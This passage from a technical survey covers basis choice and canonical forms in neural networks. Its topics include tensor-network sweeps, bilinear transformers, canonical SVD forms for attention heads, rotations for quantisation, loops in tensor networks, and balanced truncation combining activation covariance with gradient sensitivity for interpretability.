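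Finally, ODT finds a canonical form for the tree, but different trees can compute the same function. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ in its first layer and squares it in the second, while another computes x₁² and x₂² and then multiplies them. Both return x₁²x₂², but the bond between the layers has rank 1 in the first network and rank 2 in the second, so no change of basis on that bond relates them. The singular values from ODT therefore depend on the tree as well as the function, although they are invariant under changes of basis on the bonds. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) shows that two such networks compute the same function exactly when their tensors agree after averaging over all orderings of the input indices. Symmetrising each core separately does not give this average. The paper uses the average in a similarity measure computed with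 the same kind of Gram recursion.

### The performance of tensor-based transformers

This method requires a network built from products instead of ordinary activation functions, so its value for language models depends on whether such networks perform well enough. Most current models use gated MLP layers called SwiGLU, which differ from bilinear layers only in applying a smooth nonlinear function to one of the two factors. Pearce and colleagues compared the two in six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, which needed 6 percent fewer passes to match the bilinear result. With equal training time, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU.

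Replacing the MLP layers is not enough to make a transformer a tensor network, because attention still contains a softmax. *Bilinear attention* omits the softmax and multiplies two sets of attention scores entry by entry. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four language models of about 500 million parameters, one for each combination of the two MLP types and the two attention types. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. The fully tensor-based model needed about 4 percent more batches than the standard one to reach the same loss.

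That figure is uncertain because the models with bilinear attention had about 10 percent more parameters and Riggs assumed equal speed per step, although softmax attention ran much faster with its optimised code. At the size of the smallest GPT-2, the tensor variants did much worse, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for softmax attention at that size. Taking all this into account, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better than softmax attention. The models also normalise their queries and keys, an operation that doesn't fit into a tensor network.

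Bilinear attention is less expressive than softmax attention in that the rank of its matrix of attention scores is bounded, however long the text is. The entrywise product of two matrices of rank k has rank at most k², so with heads of width 64 the bound is 4,096.

The results are stronger in image recognition. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) replaced the activation functions and the softmax in a modern family of vision models with products and powers. Its model with 26 million parameters and polynomial attention reached 84.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs. The standard model of the same size reached 83.6 percent, but the polynomial model used about 30 percent more computation per image. Restoring activation functions made the paper's models worse.

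These networks needed care to train because multiplying large numbers gives larger ones, and the growth compounds with depth. Wang and colleagues scaled each layer's contribution by a learned factor between 0 and 1 and added extra skip connections, which let them train networks of up to 200 layers. A skip connection fits into a χ-net core, since xₖ is the product of xₖ and the constant 1. But their networks also normalise each input separately, so ODT does not apply exactly to them without modification.

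Theory gives a reason to expect products to do well. Queiruga argues in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* that gated layers succeed because of the quadratic term they contain. In the paper's analysis of function reconstruction, their loss falls as P⁻³ with the number of parameters P, compared with P⁻² for plain MLPs, so doubling the parameters divides the loss by 8 instead of 4. Bilinear layers keep the quadratic term, but the result may not carry over from function reconstruction to language.

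Deployed language models still use gated layers by default. Pearce and colleagues' experiments suggest that the MLP layers of such a model can be made bilinear with less compute than training from scratch, although *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) concludes that a bilinear language model has to be trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from the SwiGLU layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy trained on the same data with its nonlinearity intact, and the gap was still shrinking. The converted model kept its softmax attention, so only its MLP layers became tensors.

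## Fixing the basis in ordinary transformers

A standard transformer is not a tensor network, because it applies softmax, normalisation and activation functions between multiplications. But each attention head has two bonds with no nonlinear function on them, one between queries and keys and one between values and outputs. Unless the model uses rotary embeddings, two QR decompositions and a small SVD put each bond exactly into canonical form. The rest of the model allows far fewer changes of basis.

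### A canonical form for one head

Let W_Q and W_K be the query and key matrices of a head of width k in a model of width d, so each has k rows and d columns. The scores depend only on the product M = W_QᵀW_K. To find the canonical form, one

1. factors the two tall matrices, W_Qᵀ = Q₁R₁ and W_Kᵀ = Q₂R₂,
2. computes the SVD of the small core, R₁R₂ᵀ = USVᵀ, and
3. takes √S(Q₁U)ᵀ as the new query matrix and √S(Q₂V)ᵀ as the new key matrix.

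The product is the same as before, because

M = Q₁R₁R₂ᵀQ₂ᵀ = (Q₁U)S(Q₂V)ᵀ.

This is an SVD of M, but the only SVD one has to compute is that of the k by k core. With d = 4,096 and k = 128, M has almost 17 million entries and the core has 16,384. The procedure sweeps from both ends of a two-tensor chain and leaves the orthogonality centre on the bond.

Take a head of width 2 whose query matrix has rows (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0) and whose key matrix has rows (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2). The score between tokens x and y is

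3x₁y₃ + (x₁ + 2x₂)(y₃ + 2y₄).

The core has rows (4, 2) and (2, 4), with singular values 6 and 2. In canonical form the same score is

3(x₁ + x₂)(y₃ + y₄) + (x₁ − x₂)(y₃ − y₄).

One head dimension now compares sums and the other compares differences. Dropping the difference dimension removes 10 percent of M's squared norm. In the original description, dropping the first dimension removes 22.5 percent and dropping the second removes 62.5 percent.

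If the singular values are all distinct, the only remaining freedom is to flip the sign of a query dimension together with its key dimension. (Splitting S equally between the two matrices is a convention.) The values and outputs work the same way, with W_O W_V in place of M. Theus and colleagues treat the two products themselves as the canonical representation of a head, without decomposing them. This is enough to compare heads but provides no internal axes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes that a measurement of W_Q alone describes the chosen representation and not the head.

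The change of basis also applies to biases, so they need a small adjustment (*Architecture Before the Formula*, 2026). A key bias adds the same number to all of a query's scores, which does not change the softmax, so one can set it to zero. Appending a constant 1 to the input allows the matrix to include a query bias.

A dimension can have a large singular value without affecting the attention weights. If every token has the same key component along it, the dimension adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, and the softmax cancels it. In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply each singular value by the geometric mean of the variances of the tokens' projections onto the query-side and key-side singular vectors. They truncated four of the 12 layers in RoBERTa-base, a language model, keeping 29 of 64 dimensions per head on average. The model's F1 score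 on a reading test, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, fell only from 83.01 to 82.85.

They also compared the two rankings on another reading test, in four layers that tolerate truncation badly. The F1 score fell from 70.81 to 59.77 with their ranking and to 20.73 with singular values alone, even though ranking by singular values kept about ten more dimensions per head. The canonical form is exact, but it does not order dimensions by their importance for real text.

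### Rotary embeddings

With rotary embeddings, the score between tokens at distance τ is xᵀW_QᵀR(τ)W_K y, where R(τ) rotates pairs of head dimensions. The matrix W_QᵀR(τ)W_K therefore changes with distance, and the SVD of M = W_QᵀW_K diagonalises it only at τ = 0.

Suppose the two head dimensions in the example form a rotary pair. For x = (1, 0, 0, 0) and y = (0, 0, 1, 0), the original and the canonical matrices both give a score of 4 at distance zero. At a distance where the rotation R is a quarter turn, the original matrices give −2 and the canonical ones give 0, so the canonical matrices define a different head.

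One can use the remaining freedom, a rotation and a rescaling within each pair, to give the pair's query and key weights equal norms and make its two query rows perpendicular, with the longer one first. But one cannot mix pairs or sort them by importance, because each pair has its own rate of rotation.

Rotary embeddings do not act on the values and outputs, so the canonical form for those matrices remains exact. In grouped-query attention, all the heads in a group must share one basis. Without rotary embeddings, stacking the group's transposed query matrices into one tall matrix before the QR step gives a shared basis for the queries and keys. Stacking the output matrices gives one for the values.

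Sanyal and colleagues nevertheless used the SVD of M as an approximation in Llama-2-7B, which has rotary embeddings. Truncating layers 8 to 11 raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to 5.58, while truncating layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11. They argue that the error cannot grow with distance because rotations preserve length. But their bound is small only if the new queries and keys stay close to the old ones in the head's own coordinates, and the replacement matrices in their formula use the singular axes instead. That changes the scores even if one drops nothing, as in the example, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of truncation.

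### Identity queries

*W_K, W_V is probably all you need* (Karbevski and Mijoski, 2025) fixes a basis by turning the query matrix into the identity. The query matrices of all heads are stacked into one d by d matrix W_Q, which is assumed to be invertible. Using W_Q as the change of basis for the residual stream turns the stream x into W_Q x, the query matrix into the identity, and the key and value matrices into W_K W_Q⁻¹ and W_V W_Q⁻¹. Each head's query is then a block of stream coordinates. The queries do not change, so this choice, unlike the SVD, is compatible with rotary embeddings.

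However, it uses up the freedom to choose the stream's basis. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that in a transformer without normalisation, one can turn the query matrix of any single layer into the identity. Doing so in every layer would require a different stream basis at each depth. The skip connection around the MLP prevents this because it carries the vector past the MLP unchanged, still in the old basis. They prove the result for all layers only when that skip connection is absent or all layers share the same weights.

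The rule also leaves the heads' internal bases free. Applying any invertible matrix inside each head and then absorbing the new W_Q into the stream gives another model with identity queries and the same outputs. With 12 heads of width 64, this remaining gauge freedom has 12 × 64² = 49,152 dimensions.

Karbevski and Mijoski also trained small GPT-style models with identity queries from scratch.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss |
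|---|---|---|
| Standard | 124 million | 3.016 |
| Standard, smaller MLP | 117 million | 3.026 |
| Standard, narrower stream | 118 million | 3.027 |
| Identity queries | 117 million | 3.018 |
| Identity queries, larger MLP | 124 million | 3.004 |

These models have LayerNorm and all the usual skip connections, so the theorems do not cover them. The differences are small, and each comes from a single run. The models with identity queries also used half the usual attention scale and about a third of the weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the query matrices. The results suggest that a transformer can learn about as well without query matrices, but not that a trained transformer can be rewritten this way.

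### Working only with invariants

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose to avoid choosing a basis by rewriting the model in quantities that no change of basis affects. For the heads, these are the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V. For the stream, they use the Gram matrix G = XXᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between the token vectors of a text (the rows of X). In their prototype, attention scores are a learned function of these inner products, and each token's update is a weighted average of the token vectors themselves. If A is the matrix of attention weights, the layer maps G to AGAᵀ, which can be computed without coordinates.

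This prototype has no learned value or output matrices, because general ones would break the rotational symmetry. Storing the products also takes more memory than storing their factors. In a model of width 768, the product W_O W_V for a head of width 64 has 589,824 entries, while the two factors together have 98,304. Training the product directly requires a constraint that keeps its rank at 64 or below. François and Ravera return to ordinary matrices by splitting the SVD of the product evenly between the two factors, which gives the canonical form above.

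François and Ravera also describe a version that keeps vectors. It computes the SVD of X and rotates the stream into the basis of right singular vectors. This removes the arbitrary rotation, up to signs and degenerate singular values, but the axes depend on the text, which makes it hard to give an axis a fixed meaning across documents. They report no experiments, so it is unknown whether a model built this way would train well.

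### Rotating the residual stream

Once the RMSNorm gains are in the neighbouring weights, the residual stream allows one rotation for the whole model. An obvious choice is to rotate to principal components. One averages xxᵀ over the stream vectors from sample text and takes the eigenvectors of the result as axes, in descending order of eigenvalue. SliceGPT does this and deletes the last axes. As *IrekoGPT* (2026) writes the rule, it chooses the matrix U with orthonormal columns that minimises

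‖Z − ZUUᵀ‖²,

where the rows of Z are the stream vectors. The best axes differ between layers, which is why SliceGPT needs its extra matrices on the skip connections.

Rotation alone changes the model only by adding rounding error and those extra matrices, but deleting directions soon lowers accuracy. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* reports that the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.5 percent on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. With SliceGPT, it averaged 65.8 percent after losing 10 percent of its stream dimensions and 54.0 percent after losing 30 percent. The paper's own method, which also accounts for how sensitive the output is to each direction, scored 66.3 and 55.7 percent at the same two levels. The bilinear image classifier, by contrast, could do without 70 percent of its hidden dimensions, though a language model has a far harder task and many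 more outputs.

*Quantisation*, which stores numbers with fewer bits, uses the same freedom without deleting anything. Four bits allow only 16 different values, which must span the range from the smallest coordinate to the largest. In trained transformers, a few stream coordinates are often far larger than the rest, so the steps between the 16 values become too coarse to represent the others accurately. A rotation spreads the large values across coordinates. For example, multiplying the vector (10, 1, −1, 0) by a 4 by 4 *Hadamard matrix*, an orthogonal matrix whose entries here are all ½ or −½, gives (5, 4, 6, 5). The vector's length is unchanged, but its largest entry falls from 10 to 6.

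QuaRot (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses random Hadamard rotations. Later methods learn the rotation. *ThinQuant* (Makni, Lucas and Mazumder, 2026) chooses a rotation to keep the largest coordinates small. It projects a large sample of activation vectors onto thousands of random directions, keeps the few vectors that most often give the largest projection, and fits the rotation to those. In Llama-3.1-405B with 4-bit weights and activations, this gave a perplexity of 2.97, compared with 3.48 for QuaRot with the same rounding method and 1.44 for the unquantised model.

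For Llama-3-70B, Makni and colleagues fit the shared rotation to only 161 vectors in a stream of 8,192 dimensions. Those vectors determine what the rotation does to at most 161 dimensions, and a random Hadamard rotation fills in the rest. This took 12 minutes and gave a perplexity of 5.63. SpinQuant, which trains the rotation through the whole quantised network, reached a lower perplexity of 5.05 but took 16.7 GPU hours.

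Many different bases therefore serve this purpose about equally well, and the best one depends on the hardware. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that for some number formats, transforms confined to small blocks of coordinates work better than one global rotation. *ReSpinQuant* (2026) finds that a separate rotation for each layer also helps a little, with a 4-bit perplexity for LLaMA-3 8B of 7.24, compared with 7.50 for SpinQuant and 7.82 for QuaRot. The fact that a basis quantises well is evidence of how the coordinates are spread, but little evidence of what the network represents.

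### Why a sweep cannot cross the whole model

A QR sweep depends on passing the remainder R from one tensor to the next. Suppose a ReLU layer computes h = ReLU(Ax), and factor A into RQ, where Q has orthonormal rows. To pass R on to the next weight matrix, one would need

ReLU(RQx) = R·ReLU(Qx).

The off-diagonal part of R mixes units, so it cannot be moved past the nonlinearity. In a ReLU layer, only positive rescalings can be moved past it, so the sweep reduces to scaling each unit's incoming weights to length 1 and multiplying its outgoing weights by the original length. In a GELU layer, even these rescalings cannot be moved past the nonlinearity.

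Residual connections cause a separate problem, which would remain even if every layer were bilinear. A block turns the stream x into x + F(x). A remainder taken from the block's last matrix multiplies F(x) but not the copy of x that bypasses the block, so the next layer cannot absorb it.

The skip connection also creates a loop in the network diagram. Cutting a bond inside the block does not separate the earlier layers from the later ones, because the stream still connects them. Cutting the stream at one token position does not separate them either, because attention links that position to others. Canonical forms require a cut that splits the network in two, because a sweep turns the tensors on each side of the cut into an isometry. Cutting a bond in a loop leaves the network connected, so the singular values at that bond are no longer Schmidt coefficients.

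### How physicists treat loops

A loop in a tensor network can carry correlations that affect nothing outside it. For example, suppose three matrices A, B and C form a ring whose value is the trace of ABC. Replacing each matrix with a block-diagonal matrix that contains two copies of it doubles both the trace and the width of each bond. One copy is superfluous, because we can delete it and multiply the result by 2. Ranking the directions at any single bond does not reveal this, because the two copies look equally important there.

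Glen Evenbly addressed this problem in *Gauge fixing, canonical forms, and optimal truncations in tensor networks with closed loops* (2018). The method joins the network to a copy of itself and leaves one bond open in each. The result, called the bond's environment, describes how the rest of the network responds to changes at that bond. Evenbly chooses the gauge so that two matrices computed from the environment, one for each end of the bond, are multiples of the identity. On a tree, this gives the usual canonical form. In a network with loops, the resulting bond weights do not give the error of a truncation, so Evenbly optimises each truncation against the whole environment. Computing the environment takes a lot of computation in a large network.

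*Isometric Tensor Network States in Two Dimensions* (Zaletel and Pollmann, 2020) instead restricts the network to isometries arranged on a grid so that they all point towards one row and one column. The orthogonality centre lies where these cross, and averages near it are easy to compute, as in a chain. But not every state on a grid has such a form with bonds of a given size. Moving the special row or column also requires an approximation, whereas in a chain one QR decomposition moves the centre exactly.

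A third approach uses approximate environments. *Gauging tensor networks with belief propagation* (Tindall and Fishman, 2023) assigns each bond two matrices called messages, one in each direction. Each message estimates the Gram matrix of everything behind it. To update the message leaving a tensor, the algorithm joins the tensor to its copy and inserts the messages arriving on its other bonds. It repeats these updates until the messages stop changing, then uses them to choose a gauge at each bond. On a tree, the messages are the exact Gram matrices, and the result is Vidal's form. On a network with loops, the calculation treats a tensor's neighbours as if they were connected only through that tensor. The gauge transformation still preserves the network exactly, but the bond weights are only estimates of importance, and they are poor where correlations around loops are strong.

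All three methods assume that the network consists of multiplications and sums, so they could apply to the residual connections of a transformer built from bilinear layers and bilinear attention. In a standard transformer, the activation functions would prevent these methods from working, just as they prevent the sweep from working.

### Local frames in Llama

*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) studies a different kind of loop in a standard language model. The loops connect groups of similar activations within one layer, and the aim is to find out whether one set of axes can describe all the groups.

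Javidnia took about 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, sorted them into 128 clusters, and gave each cluster its own 32 principal components as local axes. Edges connect neighbouring clusters. For each edge, a linear regression on the activations near the boundary, written in both clusters' coordinates, gives an orthogonal matrix Q that converts coordinates from one cluster to the other. A second orthogonal matrix P comes directly from the overlap between the two sets of axes. The product g = PᵀQ is the defect of the edge, and it equals the identity when P = Q.

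The gauge fixing uses a *spanning tree*, a set of edges that reaches every cluster without closing a loop. The procedure starts from one cluster and gives each new cluster a rotation that turns the defect on the edge leading to it into the identity. Each edge outside the tree closes exactly one loop, and the defect left on it is the *holonomy*, the product of the defects around that loop. If any holonomy isn't the identity, no choice of rotations removes the defects from all the edges.

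The largest connected group had 90 clusters, joined by 89 tree edges and 84 other edges, each of which closes a loop. Javidnia measures the mismatch of a loop product h as ‖h − I‖/√(2k), with k = 32, which is 0 for perfect agreement and about 1 for a random rotation. The mean over the 84 loops was 0.554, compared with 1.002 when random local axes replaced the principal components. For a loop with a mismatch of 0.554, the mean cosine between a direction and its image is 0.69, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. With principal components, the mean mismatch across six layers ranged from 0.430 (layer 12) to 0.668 (layer 4), and at layer 16 of two other models it was 0.546 and 0.690.

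These numbers do not establish that the mismatch is a property of the model rather than of the chosen coordinates. Javidnia describes it as gauge-invariant, but the proof assumes that g maps one cluster's coordinates to the other's. In fact, g starts and ends in the same cluster, because Q maps to the other cluster and Pᵀ maps back. Rotating the axes of the starting cluster u by O_u and those of the other cluster v by O_v turns g into O_uᵀgO_u, while the proof requires O_vᵀgO_u. The rotations therefore do not cancel around a loop, and even flipping the sign of a principal component can change the result. Multiplying the matrices Q around the loop instead would avoid this.

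The control with random axes is also weak, because two random 32-dimensional subspaces of a 3,072-dimensional space barely overlap. All the clusters share the stream's 3,072 coordinates, and translating between clusters is trivial in those coordinates, so a mismatch can arise only because each cluster keeps just 32 directions. The experiment gives evidence about whether small local descriptions fit together, but it doesn't settle whether a global description exists.

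### Turning trained networks into tensor trains

One can convert parts of the original network into matrix product states, which engineers usually call tensor trains, instead of fixing its gauge. The simplest part to convert is a single weight matrix. If the matrix has 1,024 (2¹⁰) rows and as many columns, one can replace the row number with ten two-valued indices, do the same for the column number, and pair each row index with a column index. A sweep of SVDs then turns the matrix into a chain of ten tensors. If no bond is wider than 16, the chain has fewer than 8,400 entries, compared with about a million in the matrix.

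Novikov and colleagues introduced layers of this form in *Tensorizing Neural Networks* (2015). They trained the layers in the compressed format and compressed one large layer of an image classifier by a factor of up to 200,000. *CompactifAI* (Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues, 2024) instead compresses weights that are already trained. It removed 70 percent of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and reported a 2 to 3 percent loss in accuracy after some further training.

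The canonical form of such a chain is exact, but its bonds lie inside a weight matrix and do not correspond to hidden layers. The bonds also depend on the order of the units, which is itself a gauge choice. For example, if four units have weights (1, 1, 0, 0), the weights form a 2 by 2 array of rank 1. Reordering the units to give (1, 0, 0, 1) raises the rank to 2 without changing the network's output. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) exploits a similar dependence by searching for rotations of the residual stream that make the weight matrices easier to compress with structured matrices. Its formulation includes SliceGPT as a special case.

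The other target is the function the whole network computes. In *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability* (2025), Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García build a tensor train from a model's outputs on chosen inputs, without using its weights. A small set of data points determines where the approximation has to be good. For functions that describe quantum states, they could estimate the state's topological phase, a global property that is easy to compute from a tensor train. They also used the method to hide information that a network's parameters had stored about its training data.

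This works despite activation functions and skip connections, because the calculation uses only the network's inputs and outputs. But the bonds of the new chain connect one part of the input to the next, such as neighbouring groups of pixels, and their singular values measure how strongly the function couples those parts. The chain has no counterpart to the original hidden layers, so it cannot show which intermediate steps the network used.

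## Choosing the inner product from weights, data or downstream effect

A matrix with orthonormal columns preserves lengths only if one measures length with the dot product on both sides of it. A quarter turn sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), and both vectors have length 1. But suppose the squared length of x is x₁² + 4x₂². The image is then twice as long as the original, so the quarter turn is not an isometry. In general, let the matrices N and N′ define squared length as uᵀNu in the input space and vᵀN′v in the output space. A matrix Q is an isometry if

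QᵀN′Q = N.

The usual condition, QᵀQ = I, takes both N and N′ to be the identity.

In a quantum chain, the inner product comes from physics. The squared entries of a normalised ψ are probabilities, so the dot product on the open indices has a meaning that experiments can test. The Gram matrix of everything on one side of a bond then gives an inner product on the bond. Neural networks have no such rule, even at their inputs and outputs, and this is the main gap in the analogy. Pixel values come on an arbitrary scale, and adding a constant to all the scores changes their dot products but not the softmax output. A QR sweep works on any network without activation functions or loops, but its result depends on the inner products chosen for the input and output.

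The choice of inner product also matters for interpretability work. A *probe* is a weight vector w that reads a property from a hidden vector h as w·h, and a *steering vector* v changes the model's behaviour when added to h. Both are lists of d numbers, but a change of basis D turns v into Dv and w into D⁻ᵀw, where D⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Dᵀ. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into steering vectors consistently under all invertible D sends every probe to zero. Using a probe's weights as a steering direction therefore presupposes an inner product.

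### Weights, activations and gradients

If a linear map A produces the hidden vector h = Ax, the simplest choice is the dot product on the inputs. The relevant matrix on the hidden layer is then AAᵀ, which requires no data to compute. The weight-only algorithm for bilinear networks makes this choice. It treats all input directions alike, although real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The variance along the direction of their shared brightness is 39 times the variance along the direction of their contrast, but AAᵀ gives the two directions equal weight.

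To account for this, one can average over a dataset:

C = E[hhᵀ].

Subtracting the mean of h first makes C the covariance of the activations. When the inputs have identity covariance, C equals AAᵀ, so the weight-based choice amounts to assuming that the inputs have identity covariance.

*Whitening* replaces h with C^(−1/2)h, which turns C into the identity. It corresponds to the inner product uᵀC⁻¹v, which is gauge-invariant. Under a change of basis, C becomes DCDᵀ, and

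(Du)ᵀ(DCDᵀ)⁻¹(Dv) = uᵀC⁻¹v.

Besides leaving rotations free, whitening makes every direction's variance equal to 1, so variance can no longer rank the directions.

*Principal components*, the eigenvectors of C, are unique up to sign if the variances differ, but defining them requires a dot product, because they compare the variances of directions of equal length. Yao and colleagues note that rotations and uniform rescaling preserve the leading principal subspace, but a general invertible change of basis does not. Principal components are therefore a legitimate gauge for a residual stream with its gains folded in, where the architecture allows only rotations and uniform rescaling. On a linear connection, they depend on whichever coordinates the layer had after training.

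Neither option considers what the network does with h. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to h, which differs from input to input, and define

G = E[JᵀJ].

A small change δ in the hidden vector changes the output by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the hidden vector. The average squared effect is therefore δᵀGδ, where G is the average of JᵀJ over the data. For a linear readout y = Wh, G is WᵀW. Using G as the metric makes two hidden vectors close when they produce similar outputs, but it can give great weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary.

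### The dataset as a first layer

Adding the dataset to the network as another linear layer turns a sweep that uses only weights into one that also uses data. The new layer's matrix is X/√n, where the columns of X are the n inputs. Multiplying this matrix by a vector with a 1 in position s and 0 elsewhere selects the sth input, up to the factor 1/√n. The extended network therefore takes a sample's index and returns the output for that sample.

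The sweep now starts with X. It factors X into RQ, where Q has orthonormal rows, and multiplies R into the first weight matrix A. Since RRᵀ = XXᵀ = E[xxᵀ], the new matrix AR satisfies

(AR)(AR)ᵀ = A E[xxᵀ] Aᵀ = C.

The next factorization therefore whitens the hidden layer over the dataset. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, but orthonormal hidden coordinates now have unit mean square and are uncorrelated across samples (if the data have mean zero). In a linear network, the squared norm of the whole network is the mean squared length of its output. The calculation still requires a choice of inner product. The dot product over sample indices counts every sample equally, and weighting some samples more heavily would give a different canonical form.

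In a stack of bilinear layers, adding the dataset accounts for correlations between pixels, but the norm of the tree still averages over unrelated inputs because each copy of the input has its own sample index. For a single unit that squares a standard normal input, the tree's average is E[x²]E[x²] = 1, while the true mean square of the output is E[x⁴] = 3.

### Combining variance and sensitivity

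C measures how much the activations vary, and G how much the output responds. To see how they combine, change the basis from h to Dh. Derivatives with respect to the new coordinates are JD⁻¹, so

C becomes DCDᵀ, and G becomes D⁻ᵀGD⁻¹.

In the product, the inner factors cancel:

(DCDᵀ)(D⁻ᵀGD⁻¹) = D(CG)D⁻¹.

Unlike C or G alone, CG changes only by a similarity transformation under a gauge change D, so its eigenvalues are gauge-invariant. An eigenvector v becomes Dv, just as a hidden vector does, so it represents the same direction in every gauge. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the eigenvectors are unique up to length and sign.

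Suppose a hidden layer has two uncorrelated coordinates, h₁ with variance 100 and h₂ with variance 1, and the output is y = h₂. Then the covariance is C = diag(100, 1), and the matrix for downstream effect is G = diag(0, 1). The first principal component is h₁, which has 99 percent of the variance, but keeping only that component loses the entire output. Ranking the coordinates by CG = diag(0, 1) instead puts h₂ first and gives h₁ zero weight.

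Storing h₁ in units 100 times as large reduces its variance to 0.01, so h₂ becomes the first principal component, but the function and CG stay the same. Mixing the coordinates changes CG but not its eigenvalues. If D is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then C becomes the matrix with rows (101, 1) and (1, 1), G is still diag(0, 1), and both rows of CG are (0, 1). The eigenvalues of CG are still 0 and 1, and the eigenvector for 1 is (1, 1), which is D applied to the old eigenvector (0, 1).

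Using G alone can fail in the opposite way. If the coordinates have variances 1 and 0.01 and the outputs are h₁ and 5h₂, then G = diag(1, 25) ranks h₂ first, even though h₁ contributes 1 to the output variance and h₂ only 0.25. These contributions are the eigenvalues of CG.

For a linear readout W, let H be the matrix of hidden vectors, one column for each of the n samples, divided by √n. Then C = HHᵀ and G = WᵀW, so the nonzero eigenvalues of CG equal those of (WH)(WH)ᵀ. Their square roots are the nonzero singular values of WH, which are the Schmidt coefficients of the cut through this layer when the dataset is included in the network. Orthogonalising everything below the cut makes C the identity, which is why the diagonalising pass for bilinear networks needs only the eigenvalues of G.

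In a linear network, every cut gives the same nonzero values, because these values depend only on the map from samples to outputs. Activation functions make the values differ between layers, but they also make CG less accurate, because C and G are separate averages. Suppose h is 10 for half the inputs and −0.1 for the other half, and the next stage computes ReLU(−h). Then C is about 50 and G is 0.5, so their product is about 25. Yet the mean square of the output is only 0.005, because the next stage outputs 0 when h is 10.

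### Balanced truncation

Control engineers had a version of this calculation decades earlier. They study systems with a hidden state that responds to inputs over time and determines outputs, such as an aircraft steered by a pilot. Two matrices describe the state: the controllability Gramian measures how strongly inputs can drive each direction, and the observability Gramian measures how strongly each direction affects later outputs. Engineers can change the basis of the state without changing the system's behaviour, and the two Gramians then transform like C and G.

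In 1981 Bruce Moore proposed choosing the basis in which the two Gramians are equal and diagonal. The diagonal entries are the *Hankel singular values*, the square roots of the eigenvalues of the Gramians' product. Rudolf Kalman had earlier shown how to remove state directions that do not affect the input-output behaviour. Moore's method, which engineers call *balanced truncation*, also removes directions whose Hankel singular values fall below a chosen tolerance (Corbin and Kramer, 2026, *Nonlinear balanced truncation model reduction through scalable Taylor series*).

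Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, extend the method to nonlinear systems by replacing the Gramians with the covariance of the states and the covariance of the gradients, which are C and G. They factor C = XXᵀ and G = YYᵀ, where the columns of X and Y are now sampled states and gradients, suitably scaled, and compute the SVD

YᵀX = UΣVᵀ.

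The columns of XVΣ^(−1/2) are the new axes, and in these coordinates C and G both equal Σ. One canonical form for an attention head splits its singular values evenly between queries and keys. This form is balanced in the same sense, but it uses the dot product on the stream instead of data.

The procedure never has to build C or G, which matters when the state is large. Otto and colleagues tested it on a simulated fluid jet with 100,000 state variables. Such flows are a practical example of the two-coordinate case above, because principal components tend to discard disturbances that have very little energy but can grow and dominate the later flow.

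Otto and colleagues also prove that the result is optimal in a specific sense. Let P be a projection onto r dimensions, not necessarily a perpendicular one. The quantity

Tr[G(I − P)C(I − P)ᵀ]

is the average squared length of the discarded part of h, measured with G. Its smallest possible value is the sum of the discarded σᵢ², where the σᵢ are the diagonal entries of Σ, and keeping the first r balanced axes attains it. If the states and inputs are jointly Gaussian, this quantity also bounds the mean squared error of the best prediction of the output from Ph. Network activations need not be Gaussian, so for them the bound is only a guide.

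The optimal projection can be oblique. In the mixed coordinates of the example, it sends (h₁, h₂) to (h₂, h₂). It keeps h₂, which affects the output, and replaces h₁ with the best linear estimate from the data. The projection reads along (0, 1) but writes along (1, 1). These directions differ, as expected, since probes and steering vectors transform differently.

### The local interaction basis

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reaches much the same construction from the geometry of the training loss. It starts with directions in weight space that do not affect a network's outputs on its training data. If activations never vary along some hidden direction, the weights that read that direction can change freely. If the output does not respond to a direction, the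 weights that write to it can also change freely, at least by small amounts. Assuming activations and gradients are statistically independent, the curvature of the loss in each layer factors into a Gram matrix of activations and one of gradients.

The *interaction basis* of Bushnaq and colleagues diagonalises both the activation Gram matrix C and the gradient Gram matrix G. The method first whitens the activations, then rotates to the eigenvectors of the transformed gradient matrix, which keeps the activations white. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that any invertible change of the hidden coordinates gives the same final basis, up to reflections, unless eigenvalues repeat. The axes are the eigenvectors of CG, so the method differs from balancing only in how it scales them.

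The version they tested is "local" because it uses derivatives of the next layer instead of the final output. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, start with principal components at the last layer and work backwards. At each earlier layer they

1. subtract the mean, whiten the activations and drop directions with almost no variance,
2. compute the derivatives of the next layer's new coordinates with respect to the whitened ones, for every sample,
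3. rotate to the right singular vectors of all these derivatives stacked together, and
4. drop directions with singular value zero and multiply each remaining coordinate by its singular value.

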